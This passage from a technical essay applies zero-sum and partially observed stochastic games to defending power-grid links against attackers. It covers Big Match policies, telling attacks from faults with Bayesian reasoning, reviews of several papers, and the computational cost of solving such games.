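Replacing the link leads to an absorbing state, which play can never leave. A simple good policy for the attacker is to toss a fair coin every day. Keeping the link then earns 1/2 on average that day, and replacing it gives an even chance of 1 forever or 0 forever. The defender can therefore never expect more than 1/2.

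With discounting, the defender can also guarantee 1/2. Let x be the daily probability of replacing the link and v the value, measured as a weighted average per day. The two attacker actions must be equally good for him:

x + (1 − x)γv = (1 − x)(1 − γ + γv).

The terms in v cancel, which leaves x = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), and substituting this back gives v = 1/2. The best probability is 1/11 for γ = 0.9, 1/101 for γ = 0.99 and 1/1001 for γ = 0.999, so a more patient operator should wait longer on average.

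Without discounting, every stationary policy guarantees exactly 0. If x = 0, the attacker attacks every day and the defender earns nothing. If x is positive, however small, the attacker never attacks. The defender then earns 1 a day until it replaces the link when there is no attack, and earns 0 every day after that. The table shows this for the policy that is optimal for γ = 0.99.

| Average payoff when x = 1/101 | Attacker always attacks | Attacker always lies quiet |
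|---|---|---|
| Over 100 days | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Over 1,000 days | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Over 10,000 days | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the operator knows how long the game will last, a plan that depends on the date solves the problem. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman give such a plan in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*. When k days are left, the operator replaces the link with probability 1/(k + 1). In a game of T days, this gives equal chances to replacing the link on each of the T days and to never replacing it. The average payoff is then at least 1/2 against any attacker.

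No such plan exists for an unknown, very long horizon, because the defender cannot spread equal chances over infinitely many days. Against any fixed schedule of daily probabilities, the attacker can keep the long-run average close to 0. If the link is certain to be replaced eventually, the attacker does not attack until it is. Otherwise, there is some day after which a replacement is very unlikely, and the attacker waits until that day and attacks from then on.

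This game is difficult only because attackers can change their behaviour over time. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, consider an attacker who attacks with the same probability y every day. The operator can toss a coin on the first day, replace the link on heads and keep it forever on tails. The expected payoff is y on heads and 1 − y on tails, which averages to exactly 1/2 whatever the value of y. If the attacker instead does nothing on the first day and attacks on every later day, the same policy's payoff falls to almost nothing. They also construct another game with a single irreversible change in which, even against a stationary opponent, any near-optimal policy has to respond to the opponent's past actions.

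### A rule that keeps count

Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that the operator can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 by keeping a record of the attacker's behaviour. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a full proof for a rule of this kind. Let m be the number of quiet days so far minus the number of days with an attack, and choose a whole number M in advance. Each day, replace the link with probability

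1/(m + M + 1)².

With M = 9, the operator replaces the link with probability 1/100 on the first day. This probability falls to 1/400 after ten quiet days in a row, or rises to 1/25 after five attacks in a row. Once attacks outnumber quiet days by nine, the operator replaces the link for certain.

Frequent attacks keep the defender's daily payoff low, but they make a replacement likely, and a replacement during an attack is the attacker's worst outcome. If he does not attack, a replacement is unlikely, but the defender receives 1 every day.

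The proof has two parts. The first concerns what happens once the link has been replaced. Score the situation as 1/2 as long as the operator keeps the old link, 1 after a good replacement and 0 after a bad one. With M = 9, the expected score is never below 0.45, whatever the attacker does. If he attacks today, there is a 1% chance of a score of 1. Otherwise the operator continues as if M were 8, which guarantees 0.444:

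0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.444 = 0.45.

If he lies quiet, there is a 1% chance of a score of 0, and otherwise the operator continues as if M were 10, which guarantees 0.4545:

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.4545 = 0.45.

The square in the formula makes these two results equal for every M. Both give a guarantee of M/(2(M + 1)), so the argument can proceed one day at a time.

The second part concerns the days before the replacement. Attacks can never outnumber quiet days by more than M while the operator keeps the link, so at least half of those days are quiet, apart from a shortfall of at most M/2 days. Together, the two parts show that the expected average over T days is at least

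M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

| Guaranteed average payoff | M = 9 | M = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 days | 0.405 | 0 |
| Over 1,000 days | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Over 10,000 days | 0.450 | 0.490 |

A larger M gives a better long-run guarantee but takes longer to reach it. No policy guarantees exactly 1/2. A policy that never replaces the link earns 0 against constant attacks. Any other policy has a first day on which it might replace the link, with some probability x > 0. The attacker can refrain from attacking that day and attack with probability 1/2 on each later day, which holds the long-run average to (1 − x)/2.

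Real links wear out, so a replacement is not permanent. Suppose that a new link lasts ten years on average, after which the operator faces the original choice again. A stationary policy can now guarantee a long-run average of 1/2 by replacing the link with probability 1/3,652 each day, but the average takes decades to approach that value. In the first year, the stationary policy averages only about 0.05 against constant attacks. The counting rule with M = 9 guarantees an average of 0.44 over a year, provided that the new link lasts that long. An operator who wants good results within a few years can therefore treat a ten-year replacement as roughly permanent.

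### How much has to be remembered?

The number m in the counting rule can take more and more values as the game goes on. Hansen and colleagues show in their Big Match paper that a rule is worthless if it uses a fixed, finite number of memory states but ignores the date, or if it uses only the date. A rule that uses both the date and a two-state memory is enough, but the operator has to update the memory at random and keep it secret from the attacker.

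Keeping a policy's memory secret is harder than maintaining a counter. Hansen and colleagues (2025) prove that finite memory is useless in the Big Match if the attacker can read it. They also point out that backups make a secret memory less safe, since an attacker needs to read only one copy. If a policy works even when its memory is public, backups make it more reliable, because the system can use the value that most copies contain.

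The counting rule's guarantee holds even though anyone who has watched the game can work out m. After ten years of daily decisions, m has at most a few thousand possible values, which a computer can easily handle. The operator must also know whether the attacker attacked on each past day, which is harder.

### Every finite zero-sum game has a long-run value

In 1974, Kohlberg extended Blackwell and Ferguson's result to all games with only one state that play can leave. Two years later, Bewley and Kohlberg proved that in every finite zero-sum game, the discounted value per stage approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, and the average value of a T-stage game approaches the same limit as T grows. This left open what an operator can achieve without knowing γ or T, since each value of γ or T might require a different policy.

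Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that in every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, and for any tolerance ε > 0, each player has a single policy that guarantees an expected average payoff within ε of the limit of the discounted values over every sufficiently long horizon. The same policy also works for every discount factor close enough to 1, and for the most pessimistic version of the long-run average. The limit is therefore called the uniform value. A defender who minimizes costs thus has a policy that keeps the expected average cost below the uniform value plus ε, against any attacker, over every sufficiently long horizon.

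Their policy uses a discount factor that the player keeps adjusting:

1. Start with a discount factor close to 1.
2. In each stage, play the best mixture for the present state in the game with the current discount factor.
3. Compare the payoff of the stage with the discounted value of the state that follows. If the payoff was higher, or only slightly lower, move the discount factor closer to 1. If it was clearly lower, reduce the factor, but never below its starting point.

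The player thus becomes more patient after good results and less patient after bad ones. The counting rule for the Big Match works in a similar way. With M = 9, the rule starts with a replacement probability of 1/100, which is optimal for a discount factor of 0.990. From there, ten quiet days raise the implied discount factor to 0.9975, or five attacks lower it to 0.958.

The theorem does not limit in general how long "sufficiently long" may be. In the two-state grid example, making the effective horizon ten times longer brings the discounted cost starting from N about ten times closer to the long-run average. Renault gives a game with irreversible moves that converges much more slowly. Each side can wait or act. The defender earns 0 while both wait, 1 forever if exactly one of them acts, and 0 forever if both act at once. The discounted value is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is 0.76 for γ = 0.9,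 0.91 for γ = 0.99 and 0.97 for γ = 0.999, against a limit of 1. Making the horizon ten times longer closes only about two thirds of the remaining gap.

### Policies for an uncertain horizon

Few operators could say whether their discount factor is 0.99 or 0.999. Neyman allows for this uncertainty with a broader notion of discounting, in which each stage has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and no stage has more weight than an earlier one. Ordinary discounting and a plain average over T stages both fit this definition. Two sets of weights are close if no stage's weight differs much between them. Neyman proves that for any tolerance there is a distance such that one policy is nearly optimal for all sets of weights within that distance of one another, with nearly the same guarantee for each.

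By this measure, all patient discounting schemes are close together, because each gives every stage very little weight. The weights for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 differ by at most 0.009 at any stage, although the second horizon is ten times as long. In the Big Match, however, a policy made for one discount factor fails badly for the other.

| Guaranteed payoff per day | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
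| Replace with probability 1/101 every day | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| Replace with probability 1/1001 every day | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| Counting rule with M = 9 | at least 0.405 | at least 0.445 |

The best stationary compromise between the two, a daily probability of about 1/317, guarantees only 0.24 for each. The figures for the counting rule follow from its guarantee for plain averages because, as Neyman notes, any discounted payoff is a weighted mixture of the averages over the first day, the first two days and so on. Under this weighting, the term M/(2T) becomes M(1 − γ)/2.

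An operator who still has the old link and has to satisfy several discount factors at once should consider whether the last month was quiet or full of attacks. A quiet month has already secured a good result for the short horizons, so the operator can concentrate on the long ones. After a month of attacks, the operator needs to replace the link quickly to satisfy the short horizons. With one known discount factor, the usual sunk-cost reasoning is correct, and the operator should ignore the last month.

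The guarantee depends on earlier stages having at least as much weight as later ones. A regulator might instead judge an operator on any long period, whenever it begins. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, shows that in the Big Match no policy is nearly optimal for all such periods. The counting rule relies on a good record from before the period began, which would no longer count.

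How to handle uncertain transition probabilities remains an open problem. The earlier bound on the effect of modelling errors grows with the span of the values, and an absorbing state can make that span grow in proportion to the horizon. Wrongly setting one transition probability to zero is then enough to ruin the result. If a model treats a permanent blackout as impossible when its true chance is 1 in 10,000 per day, the blackout arrives after 27 years on average, and the long-run average loss equals the daily loss during the blackout. Solan proved in 2003 that the long-run value converges to the correct one as the estimated probabilities improve, provided that impossible transitions are also impossible in the estimates. An operator would want one policy that is nearly optimal for all sufficiently good estimates at once, but Neyman lists whether such a policy exists as an unsolved question.

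### Several operators on one grid

If the players' interests are not exactly opposed, the aim is to find an approximate equilibrium for any tolerance ε. This is a set of policies from which no player can gain more than ε per stage by changing policy alone, over any sufficiently long horizon. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has such equilibria. This covers one operator facing one attacker who wants a ransom or has his own expenses.

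Nobody knows whether the same is true for three or more players, such as two neighbouring operators and an attacker. If the operators share all their information and have the same goal, they can act as a single player, and the two-player theorems apply. But their goals often differ, because better protection on one side of a border may send the attacker to the other.

When players discount the future, Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium for any number of players, so the gap concerns only undiscounted games. Neyman lists several kinds of undiscounted game for which the question is settled: irreducible games, games in which only one player has a choice in each state, and three-player games with only one state that play can leave. A three-player version of the Big Match, with two operators and one attacker, is of the last kind.

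Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite game has a long-run equilibrium if a mediator can send each player private recommendations at every stage. A coordinating body could do this for operators who share a grid, but the theorem requires it to advise every player, and an attacker is unlikely to take part.

An operator who cannot rely on any of this can instead use a maximin policy that treats all the other players as a single opponent. Neyman proved in 2003 that every player in a finite game has a long-run guarantee of this kind, however many other players there are. The policy is probably far too cautious when neighbouring operators also want to keep power flowing.

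## What if the operator cannot tell an attack from a fault?

When an attacker stopped the controllers at the smaller Polish heat and power plant in December 2025, the company at first blamed a contractor's mistake. Such an error cannot happen in the games described so far, because both players see the state at every stage. A real operator has to infer the state from messages or their absence. A silent link may be jammed or broken, and a well-made false reading looks just like a true one.

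### A silent link

Suppose that in any hour an attacker jams a certain link with probability 2%, and that in calm weather the link breaks down by itself with probability 1%. Treat the two causes as exclusive, so that they never occur in the same hour. The link then falls silent in 3% of hours, and Bayes' rule gives

P(attack | silence) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) = 2/3.

In a storm, let the probability of a natural failure rise to 10%. The same calculation gives

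P(attack | silence) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 1/6.

Allowing an attack and a fault in the same hour would raise these results by less than half a percentage point. The attacker is equally active with or without the storm, but a silent link is a much weaker sign of an attack during the storm. Storms therefore make attacks harder to identify and also increase their effect, because the operator needs the link most when power lines are failing.

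More evidence helps, though often slowly. Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds:

new odds of attack = old odds × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | fault).

In the link model used earlier, a broken link returns within an hour with probability 0.20 if both sides leave it alone, but only 0.04 if the attacker keeps attacking it. Each further hour of silence therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.96/0.80 = 1.2. In the storm, those odds start at 1 to 5 and take 13 more silent hours to reach 2 to 1, which is where they start in calm weather.

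If the false data fit the operator's model of the grid, the ratio is 1, and the odds don't change no matter how many readings arrive.

### When to treat silence as an attack

The operator has to respond to a silent link before knowing for certain whether it is jammed or broken. Suppose the operator has two options. One is to send a repair crew. If the link is jammed, the crew finds nothing to repair, the jamming continues, and the loss is 10. The other is to move the traffic to a reserve channel and look for an intruder. If the link is broken, the repair starts late and the loss is 4. The loss is zero if the response matches the cause.

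Let b be the operator's probability that the link is jammed. The expected cost is 10b for sending a crew and 4(1 − b) for looking for an intruder. These are equal at b = 2/7, about 29%, so the operator should look for an intruder in calm weather, when b is 67%, and send a crew in the storm, when b is 17%.

However, the attacker chooses the 2% attack rate, and an attacker who knows the operator's rule can change it. If the natural failure rate is f, the probability that silence means an attack stays below 2/7 as long as the attack rate is below 0.4f. The attacker can therefore jam the link in up to 0.4% of calm hours and 4% of stormy hours, ten times as often, before the operator has a reason to respond differently.

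### A game over beliefs

A partially observed stochastic game adds three things to a Markov game. They are a set of possible observations O, a law Z(o | s) that gives the probability of observation o in state s, and the probabilities of the starting states. The operator no longer sees the state, but can keep a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action d and observing o, the operator updates the belief to

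b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) × Σ b(s) q(a | s, b) P(s′ | s, a, d),

where the sum runs over all previous states s and attacks a, and the symbol ∝ means that the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The factor q(a | s, b) is the probability that the attacker chooses a. The operator therefore cannot calculate a belief without assuming something about the attacker's policy, just as the silent-link example assumed 2%.

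The belief can replace the state if the game is one-sided, meaning that one player sees everything. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, uses such a game. The attacker sees the state and the defender's observations and past actions, but not the action the defender is about to take. The attacker can therefore work out the defender's belief b, so both players know it and can base their choices on it.

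The value V(b) of a one-sided game is concave in the operator's belief b, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. A complete plan for the operator gives an action for every series of observations. Because the attacker knows the state, the highest expected cost he can force on a given plan from state s is a number C(s) that does not depend on the operator's belief. The plan's expected cost is then Σ b(s)C(s), which is a straight line in b when there are two states. V(b) is the lowest of all these lines at b, which makes it concave. In the silent-link example, V(b) is the smaller of 10b and 4(1 − b). It is zero when the operator is sure of the cause and peaks at about 2.86 when b = 2/7. Hammar states the result for rewards, where the value is convex instead, and credits a proof to Karel Horák.

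A program cannot list V at every belief because beliefs vary continuously, but it can bound V because V is concave. The line for any one plan is an upper bound on V, and straight lines between beliefs where V is already known give a lower bound. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes a method, proposed by Horák, Branislav Bošanský and Michal Pěchouček in 2017, that closes the gap between two such bounds by solving a series of one-stage games.

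The game is harder to solve when neither side sees everything. If the attacker does not know whether his jamming has set off an alarm, he has to estimate what the operator believes before he can predict the operator's next move. The operator then has to estimate that estimate, and so on. A single list of probabilities for the states no longer fully describes the situation, because each player's private observations also matter. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) and *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) address this general case.

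### An attack in three stages

The thesis by He on smart-grid communication networks models a conflict in which neither side knows the exact state. It uses strong assumptions to avoid an endless chain of estimates about the other side's estimates. Each player privately knows one part of the state. The attacker, for example, knows which weaknesses are open to attack, and the defender knows what resources are available. The two parts change independently, both players see all past actions, and each state becomes public once the game moves to the next one. Under these assumptions, both players hold the same belief about the present state.

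In this model, the defender does not know whether there is an attacker at all. Past actions are evidence, because a player's choice depends partly on what that player privately knows. Inaction is evidence too, but it can be weak. Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 50% chance of an attacker, and that an attacker would strike in only 10% of rounds. After ten quiet rounds, the probability of an attacker is still 26%.

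The game is not zero-sum, and it can end at any stage. A nonlinear program finds an equilibrium by searching for the values and the mixed strategies together. It minimises the total gap between what each player could get with a best reply and what that player gets. This gap is zero at an equilibrium.

The case study follows an attack that the EU-funded SPARKS project demonstrated. The attacker must take over an office computer, then a data server, then the machine that sends commands to a solar inverter. The game has 13 states, which combine the condition of each machine with the defence installed on it. At each stage, the attacker either strikes or waits, and the defender installs an e-mail filter, an intrusion detection system or a software patch.

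| Target | Chance that a strike succeeds | Defender uses filter | Defender uses detection | Attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer | 60% | 32% | 68% | 10% |
| Data server | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Machine controlling the inverter | 90% | 63% | 37% | 3.9% |

In He's model, the attacker mostly waits, even at the last stage, where a strike would nearly always succeed, because the defender has a good chance of breaking the attack there. The defender never uses the patch. These results depend on payoffs that He chose for illustration, and a game of this type can have other equilibria.

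The model also handles uncertainty less completely than it appears to. The solution gives a separate mixture for each state, so a defender who does not know the state must still choose which mixture to use. In He's model, the defender assumes the worst at the second stage, that the office computer has already been compromised.

Another problem is He's formula for the transition probabilities. Suppose the defender chooses detection with probability 0.5, the attacker strikes with probability 0.4, and a strike succeeds with probability 0.2. Once both have made these choices, the machine should fall with probability 0.2, but the formula multiplies all three numbers and gives 0.04. The value calculation then multiplies by 0.5 and 0.4 again, so it gives later stages too little weight.

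He leaves out natural disasters, so the defender in this model never has to tell an attack from a fault. There was also no incident data to test the recommendations against. He suggests checking that neither player gains by leaving the equilibrium, but this would only confirm that the program had solved the game correctly.

### Waiting for enough evidence

Hammar studies office and data-centre networks, where the defender faces a problem similar to a grid operator's. In one example, customers reach a company's servers through a public gateway that an attacker can also use. The defender sees security alerts, some of which come from ordinary traffic, and has to decide when to block the gateway. Blocking too early cuts off customers, while blocking too late lets the attacker do damage. Hammar proves that the best strategy is to keep the gateway open until the evidence of an intrusion reaches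 a threshold, and then block it.

For a fixed attacker policy, the concavity of V explains why. If blocking ends the game, its expected cost is a straight line in the belief, and V never lies above that line. Suppose blocking is best at two beliefs, so V touches the line at both. Between them, a concave V cannot fall below the line, so it lies on the line and blocking is best there too. The beliefs at which the defender should block therefore form a single interval. If blocking is right when an intrusion is certain, the interval runs from some threshold up to 1.

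Suppose the threshold for blocking the gateway is 50% and the defender starts with a 5% belief in an intrusion. An alert occurs in 60% of periods with an intruder and 10% of periods without one, so each alert multiplies the odds of an intrusion by six. One alert raises the belief to 24%, and a second raises it to 65%, so the defender blocks the gateway. In a noisier network, where alerts occur in 30% of periods without an intruder, the defender would need five alerts in a row.

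Hammar tests strategies on what engineers call a digital twin, a working copy of the network built from virtual machines and links:

1. Programs play the parts of customers, attackers and defenders on the copy, while it records alerts and other measurements.
2. Statistical methods turn these records into a model, including the probabilities of different alerts with and without an attack.
3. Algorithms look for a good strategy in a faster simulation of that model.
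4. The defender program uses the strategy on the copy, and the new records help to improve the model.

The virtual links to outside customers lose 0.1% of their data packets, with random bursts of 1%, so the records include some ordinary communication faults. This is a stronger test than checking a strategy only in the game it came from. According to Hammar, earlier response systems with proofs of optimality had been tested only on paper or in simulation.

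A grid operator could use the same procedure, but the copy would have to include the power system and the weather. A storm changes how often links fail, so alert statistics from calm days would give the wrong belief during one. Blocking also affects a grid differently, because cutting a link leaves the operator without measurements or control, much as jamming would, while closing a company's gateway keeps the attacker out but disrupts service to customers.

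### Testing the link with a secret signal

An operator can also create evidence rather than wait for it. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a virtual power plant, a company that runs many small solar panels, batteries and similar devices as if they were one plant. Such a company often does not know how the local grid is wired, so it cannot check readings against a model of the grid.

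The company instead makes small, secret changes to the power of some devices and watches the voltage at others. For small changes, the voltage should respond by

ΔV = x_P ΔP + x_Q ΔQ + e,

where ΔP and ΔQ are the changes in active and reactive power, the two coefficients come from earlier measurements, and e is noise from changing loads and sunshine. If the expected response is missing, someone may have falsified the readings or the commands.

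How well this test works depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Let r be the total size of the expected response over the test, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the company sets its alarm threshold halfway between "no signal" and "full signal", then at r = 2 it fails to detect 16% of missing signals and raises a false alarm in 16% of normal tests. At r = 4, both error rates are 2.3%. If bad weather doubled the noise, r would fall from 4 to 2. The company could double its signal to compensate, but larger changes disturb the grid and strain the equipment.

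A missing response does not prove an attack, because delayed packets or lost communication can also remove the signal, as Algikar and colleagues note. They separate ordinary noise from uncertainty about the attacker. The defender maintains a belief about the attack's type, timing, aggressiveness and stealth. A Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first, gives a suggested strength for the next signals, and a learning algorithm then adjusts it to current conditions.

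They tested the method in simulation on a 13-bus grid with seven devices and a 123-bus grid with 62. The task was to identify which of three attacks was under way: false measurements, false commands or blocked messages. The scores below are averages over ten runs in which the attacker changed behaviour and the grid's wiring differed from that used in training. They are macro-F1 scores, which combine missed and mistaken identifications for each type of attack. A perfect score is 1. TD3 and PPO are two standard learning algorithms.

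| Method | 13-bus grid | 123-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the game | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| TD3 alone | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| PPO with the game | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PPO alone | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Random signals, no learning | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Algikar and colleagues conclude that adding the game consistently beats learning alone, but their averages support this only for TD3. Across both grids and three test conditions, the game improved TD3's score in all six comparisons and lowered PPO's in all six. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 0.1 to 0.25 for the cases in the table. TD3's improvement on the larger grid is probably too large to be due to chance, but its lead over random signals on the smaller grid could easily be due to chance.

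It is unclear why the game helped TD3. In a test on the larger grid, it raised the signal-to-noise ratio by an average of 0.14 decibels, or about 3%, while the score rose by 0.18. The stronger signal alone seems unlikely to explain the higher score.

More importantly for a grid operator, the scores cover only the three types of attack. They measure how well the method identifies an attack that is under way, but not how often it would mistake a broken radio for a jammed one. A storm can change conditions abruptly and cause switching that alters the grid, and Algikar and colleagues acknowledge that the method may become less reliable in either case.

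### What the attacker knows

The defence for virtual power plants does as well as possible on average over the defender's belief about the attacker. Algikar and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the defender can do because of uncertainty about the attacker, but the proof assumes that the real attacker is drawn from that belief. A maximin policy doesn't need this assumption because it protects against the worst case over both what the attacker knows and what he does.

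A variation on the A/B game shows how much this knowledge matters. Losing one of the two links still causes a loss of 10 and losing the other a loss of 4, but each link is now equally likely to be the critical one. The expected loss in a single stage depends on who knows which link is critical.

| | Attacker knows | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator knows | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| Operator does not know | 5.00 | 3.50 |

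An operator who cannot tell an attack from a fault can protect each link half the time, which limits the expected loss to 5.00 even if the attacker is fully informed. Any limit that a policy guarantees against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same actions, because the fully informed attacker could ignore the extra information and act the same way.

A defender rarely knows what the attacker can see, so Hammar assumes an attacker who sees everything except the defender's next action. Hammar also counts the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as an insider attack. According to He, the attack relied on phishing e-mails, so it is probably better described as the work of outsiders who had gained an insider's view.

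An attacker's choices can reveal what he knows, so over several stages he may do better to hide it. *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Zheng, Jung and Lin, 2021) studies this problem in games where the players can see each other's actions. Suppose that the critical link stays the same, and that the operator sees which link the attacker hits but learns the damage only after the game. An attacker who hits the critical link at the first stage causes an expected loss of 5.00 there, but reveals which link is critical and can force only 2.86 per stage afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 30.7. If he instead ignores what he knows and picks a link at random at every stage, the total is 35.0.

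In the silent-link example, the maximin policy differs from one based on a belief. At an attack rate of 2%, an operator who sends a repair crew after every silence in a storm expects to lose 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 per hour. If the attacker notices and jams the link in half of all stormy hours, the loss rises to 5 per hour. An operator who treats every silence as an attack loses 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 per hour through delayed repairs, however often the attacker strikes. This is the maximin policy if the attack rate has no known limit. The operator loses twice as much as by sending crews if the 2% estimate is right. However, the loss depends only on the natural failure rate, which the operator can estimate from maintenance and weather records.

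## Can the games be solved for a grid of realistic size?

Value iteration needs a table entry for every combination of a state and a pair of actions, one from each side. With 12 links that each either work or fail, the game has 2¹² = 4,096 states. If each side can act on up to two links per stage, it has 79 possible actions, so the table has about 25.6 million entries (4,096 × 79 × 79). Computing each entry requires averaging over as many as 4,096 next states. One round of value iteration therefore takes up to about 10¹¹ multiplications, plus 4,096 linear programs, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

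With 50 links there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ states, and storing one number for each would take 9 petabytes. The number of actions grows much more slowly. If each side can act on at most two links at a time, it has 1,276 actions, so the linear program for any one state is still easy to solve. If each of the 2,383 nodes in Korkali and colleagues' model of the Polish grid had one link, the game would have more than 10⁷¹⁷ states, even if the state left out the weather and the condition of the power lines.

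### Games in which the players take turns

An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. For a Markov game, the input is normally the full list of states, actions, costs and probabilities. For 50 links, this list is too long to write down, so even a polynomial algorithm can be useless.

The best results concern turn-based games, in which only one player has a choice in each state. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, analysed a method that works as follows:

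1. Pick one action for the defender in each of the defender's states.
2. Find the attacker's best reply and the resulting cost from every state.
3. Wherever another action would lower the defender's cost, given those costs, switch to it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no switch helps.

They proved that the number of rounds is at most proportional to

m/(1 − γ) × log(n/(1 − γ)),

where n is the number of states and m the total number of actions. For a fixed discount factor the method is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the costs and probabilities have. The bound does depend on γ. With γ = 0.9999944, the factor for hourly stages and a 5% annual discount, the bound is more than 17,000 times as large as for γ = 0.9.

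Progress on games without discounting is recent. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by an unreleased internal model, for turn-based games with average payoffs and chance moves. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it in a family of related results on mean-payoff and parity games. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the input length L but far more slowly than an exponential. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the bound as 2 to a power proportional to (log L)².

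Lu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for games in which chance decides the next move in only a fixed number k of positions. The algorithm removes these positions one at a time, replacing each with an end point of unknown value x and then finding the x consistent with the rest of the game. Each removal roughly squares the running time, so the total is N to a power proportional to 2ᵏ, where N measures the size of the game. This works well for a board game with two or three dice rolls, but in a grid game chance follows almost every pair of actions, so k can reach 25.6 million in the 12-link game.

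Grid games are also not turn-based, since neither side knows which links the other has chosen. An operator could still bound the value by solving two turn-based versions, one where the attacker moves second, which gives an upper bound, and one where the defender does, which gives a lower bound. In the two-state A/B game, these bounds are 22.66 and 0, while the true value from the calm state is 10.73. Bounds this wide are a poor guide to the value, and both turn-based solutions use fixed choices where players in the real game should randomize.

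Once the optimal fixed choices in a turn-based game are known, solving linear equations gives the exact values. When players move simultaneously, the values can be irrational, so an algorithm can usually only approximate them.

### A new result for simultaneous moves

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) covers simultaneous moves. Its method applies to any function that shrinks the largest difference between two lists of numbers, as the Shapley operator does. The method starts with a cube that contains the true values of all the states and shortens each side by one eighth in every step. For each state, it must find which end of the range can move inwards without cutting off the true value. It first gets weak answers by splitting the states into two halves and solving smaller problems, then combines many of these answers by majority vote.

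Algorithms can approximate the values of discounted simultaneous-move games in quasi-polynomial time, even when γ is extremely close to 1. Value iteration has no such guarantee, because its number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time method exists.

For an operator the result changes little. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the running time is

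(log(1/((1 − γ)ε)))^(C log² d),

where d is the number of states, ε the permitted error and C a constant that Soleymani and Farina leave unspecified. For the 12-link game with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 10⁵⁸ operations even if C is only 1. Value iteration reaches the same accuracy in 44 rounds. For 50 links, either method would first need to store the values of 10¹⁵ states.

The result also does not settle the average-cost game with simultaneous moves, where play may get stuck in an absorbing state. An older general method for approximating the value of such games takes time doubly exponential in the number of states.

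### Making the game smaller

The list of states is the main obstacle, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid writing it out. *Scalable Solutions of Markov Games for Smart-Grid Infrastructure Protection* (Ma, Yau and Rao, 2013) is an early attempt for power grids. Two simple ways of shrinking a game show the possible benefits and drawbacks of approximation.

The modeller can merge states that lead to nearly the same future. If all 50 links are identical, only the number of failed links matters, which leaves 51 states with no loss of accuracy. With five types of link and ten links of each type, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 states, still few enough for value iteration.

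Merging can also work when the links are not identical. In Guo and colleagues' five-bus game, the expected future cost after losing one pair of sensors ranges from $2,219 to $2,331, depending on the pair. Using the midpoint for every pair changes the discounted entries, and therefore the value of that table, by at most $17. By comparison, the entries for unprotected pairs are all above $1,400.

The same shortcut fails if some links back each other up. Suppose two towns each depend on two parallel lines, and either line can supply its town alone. Two failed lines cause a blackout only if they serve the same town. A model that records only the number of failed lines has the same state whether or not there is a blackout, but an attacker would always aim for the blackout.

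Another approach is to leave out states in which many links have failed, and assume a very high cost if the game reaches one. If that cost is at least as high as the true one, the solution is still a valid upper limit on the defender's cost. But many states must be kept, because several links are often down at once even without an attack. With a natural failure rate of 1% per stage and a 20% chance of recovery, each link is down 4.8% of the time. If 50 such links fail independently, more than three are down at once 21% of the time. More than seven are down only 0.2% of the time, but keeping every state with up to seven failures leaves about 118 million states.

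### Learning from play

A learning method does not need the transition probabilities in advance, and it can concentrate on states that actually occur. Michael Littman's minimax-Q, published in 1994, is the standard method for zero-sum Markov games and the one Liu and colleagues used for damping control. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a, d) of the total cost for each state s, attack a and defence d. Each stage of simulated play goes as follows:

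1. In the present state s, each side usually follows its current policy, but sometimes picks an action at random to explore.
2. The simulation returns the stage cost c and the next state s′.
3. The program updates one entry, replacing Q(s, a, d) with (1 − α)Q(s, a, d) + α[c + γV(s′)].
4. It solves the linear program for the new table of state s, which gives an updated value V(s) and new mixtures.
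5. It lowers the learning rate α and continues from s′.

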